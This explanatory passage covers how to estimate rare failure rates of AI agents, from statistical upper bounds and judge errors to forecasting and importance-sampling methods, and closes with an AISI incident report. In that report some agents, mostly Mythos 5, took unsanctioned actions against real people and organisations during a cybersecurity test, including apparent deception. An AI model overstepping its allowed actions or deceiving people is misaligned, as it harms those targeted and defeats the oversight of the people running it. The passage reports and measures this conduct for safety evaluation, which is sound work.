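If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n.

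| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

If an agent passes 300 trials without a failure, that is good evidence that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. But it is almost no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about three times in four.

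The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. Running one prompt 300 times sets a bound for that prompt only. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and any mistakes distort the count more as failures become rarer. If an agent lies in 1 answer in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, 10,000 answers will contain about 10 lies and produce about 100 false alarms. Someone therefore has to check the flagged answers before using the count.

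### Forecasting failures before they happen

A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate low rates from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that some prompts are more likely to produce a failure than others, even if none has produced one yet. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

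In the pattern they use, the highest probability is 10 to some negative power, and each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies that power by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The power has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, so it should be −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce the failure about once in 49 answers, although no prompt in the test did so more than once in 1,000 answers.

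Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models with requests for dangerous information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. They also tried a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of extrapolating from the ten riskiest. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, making the worst case look safer than it was. Fleeson and Jayawickreme's simulation depends on a similar bell-curve assumption about human acts.

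A factor of ten is still a lot when deciding whether to release a model. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in actual use, so their method can't account for a kind of request that nobody sampled.

Failures can also be rare among the answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

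An automated judge scored those answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one answer for about 63 per cent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, so its errors probably explain little of Llama's 74 per cent, unless it erred more often on Llama's answers.

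To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Suppose 25 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 500 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Each harmful answer counts as 1/500, so the estimated rate for the original is (25 × 1/500) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

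The correction works only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable if the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. A tester might miss that kind of failure entirely, or find one example that is weighted so heavily that it dominates the result.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the prompts used to produce it. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates also varied substantially with the set of prompts.

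### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts that AISI judged most serious failed, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

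Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. But that figure pools seven models that behaved differently. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval for the rate |
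|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the nine runs as independent. Runs that influence one another provide less information than independent ones, and here later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity.

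The conditions also limit what the rate can show. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access. Without it, they couldn't have reached anyone outside the test, so a clean record would not have been evidence about the agents. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. Those filters might have blocked some of the actions, so the rate is better evidence of what the models themselves tend to do but a worse estimate of what the public would encounter.

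In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. This was an unusually strong temptation, but AISI reports that agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI isn't yet sure when they understood that their actions were real. This matters for judging their character, because deceiving someone in what you believe is a simulation is different from knowingly deceiving a real person.

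Despite these doubts, the incident disproves any claim that Mythos 5 never acts this way. It doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would do so in ordinary use, which would also depend on how often similar conditions arise. If they arose in one agent task in 100,000, and Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of those tasks, as it did in AISI's test, they would add about two incidents per million tasks, compared with about 2,100 if they arose in one task in 100.
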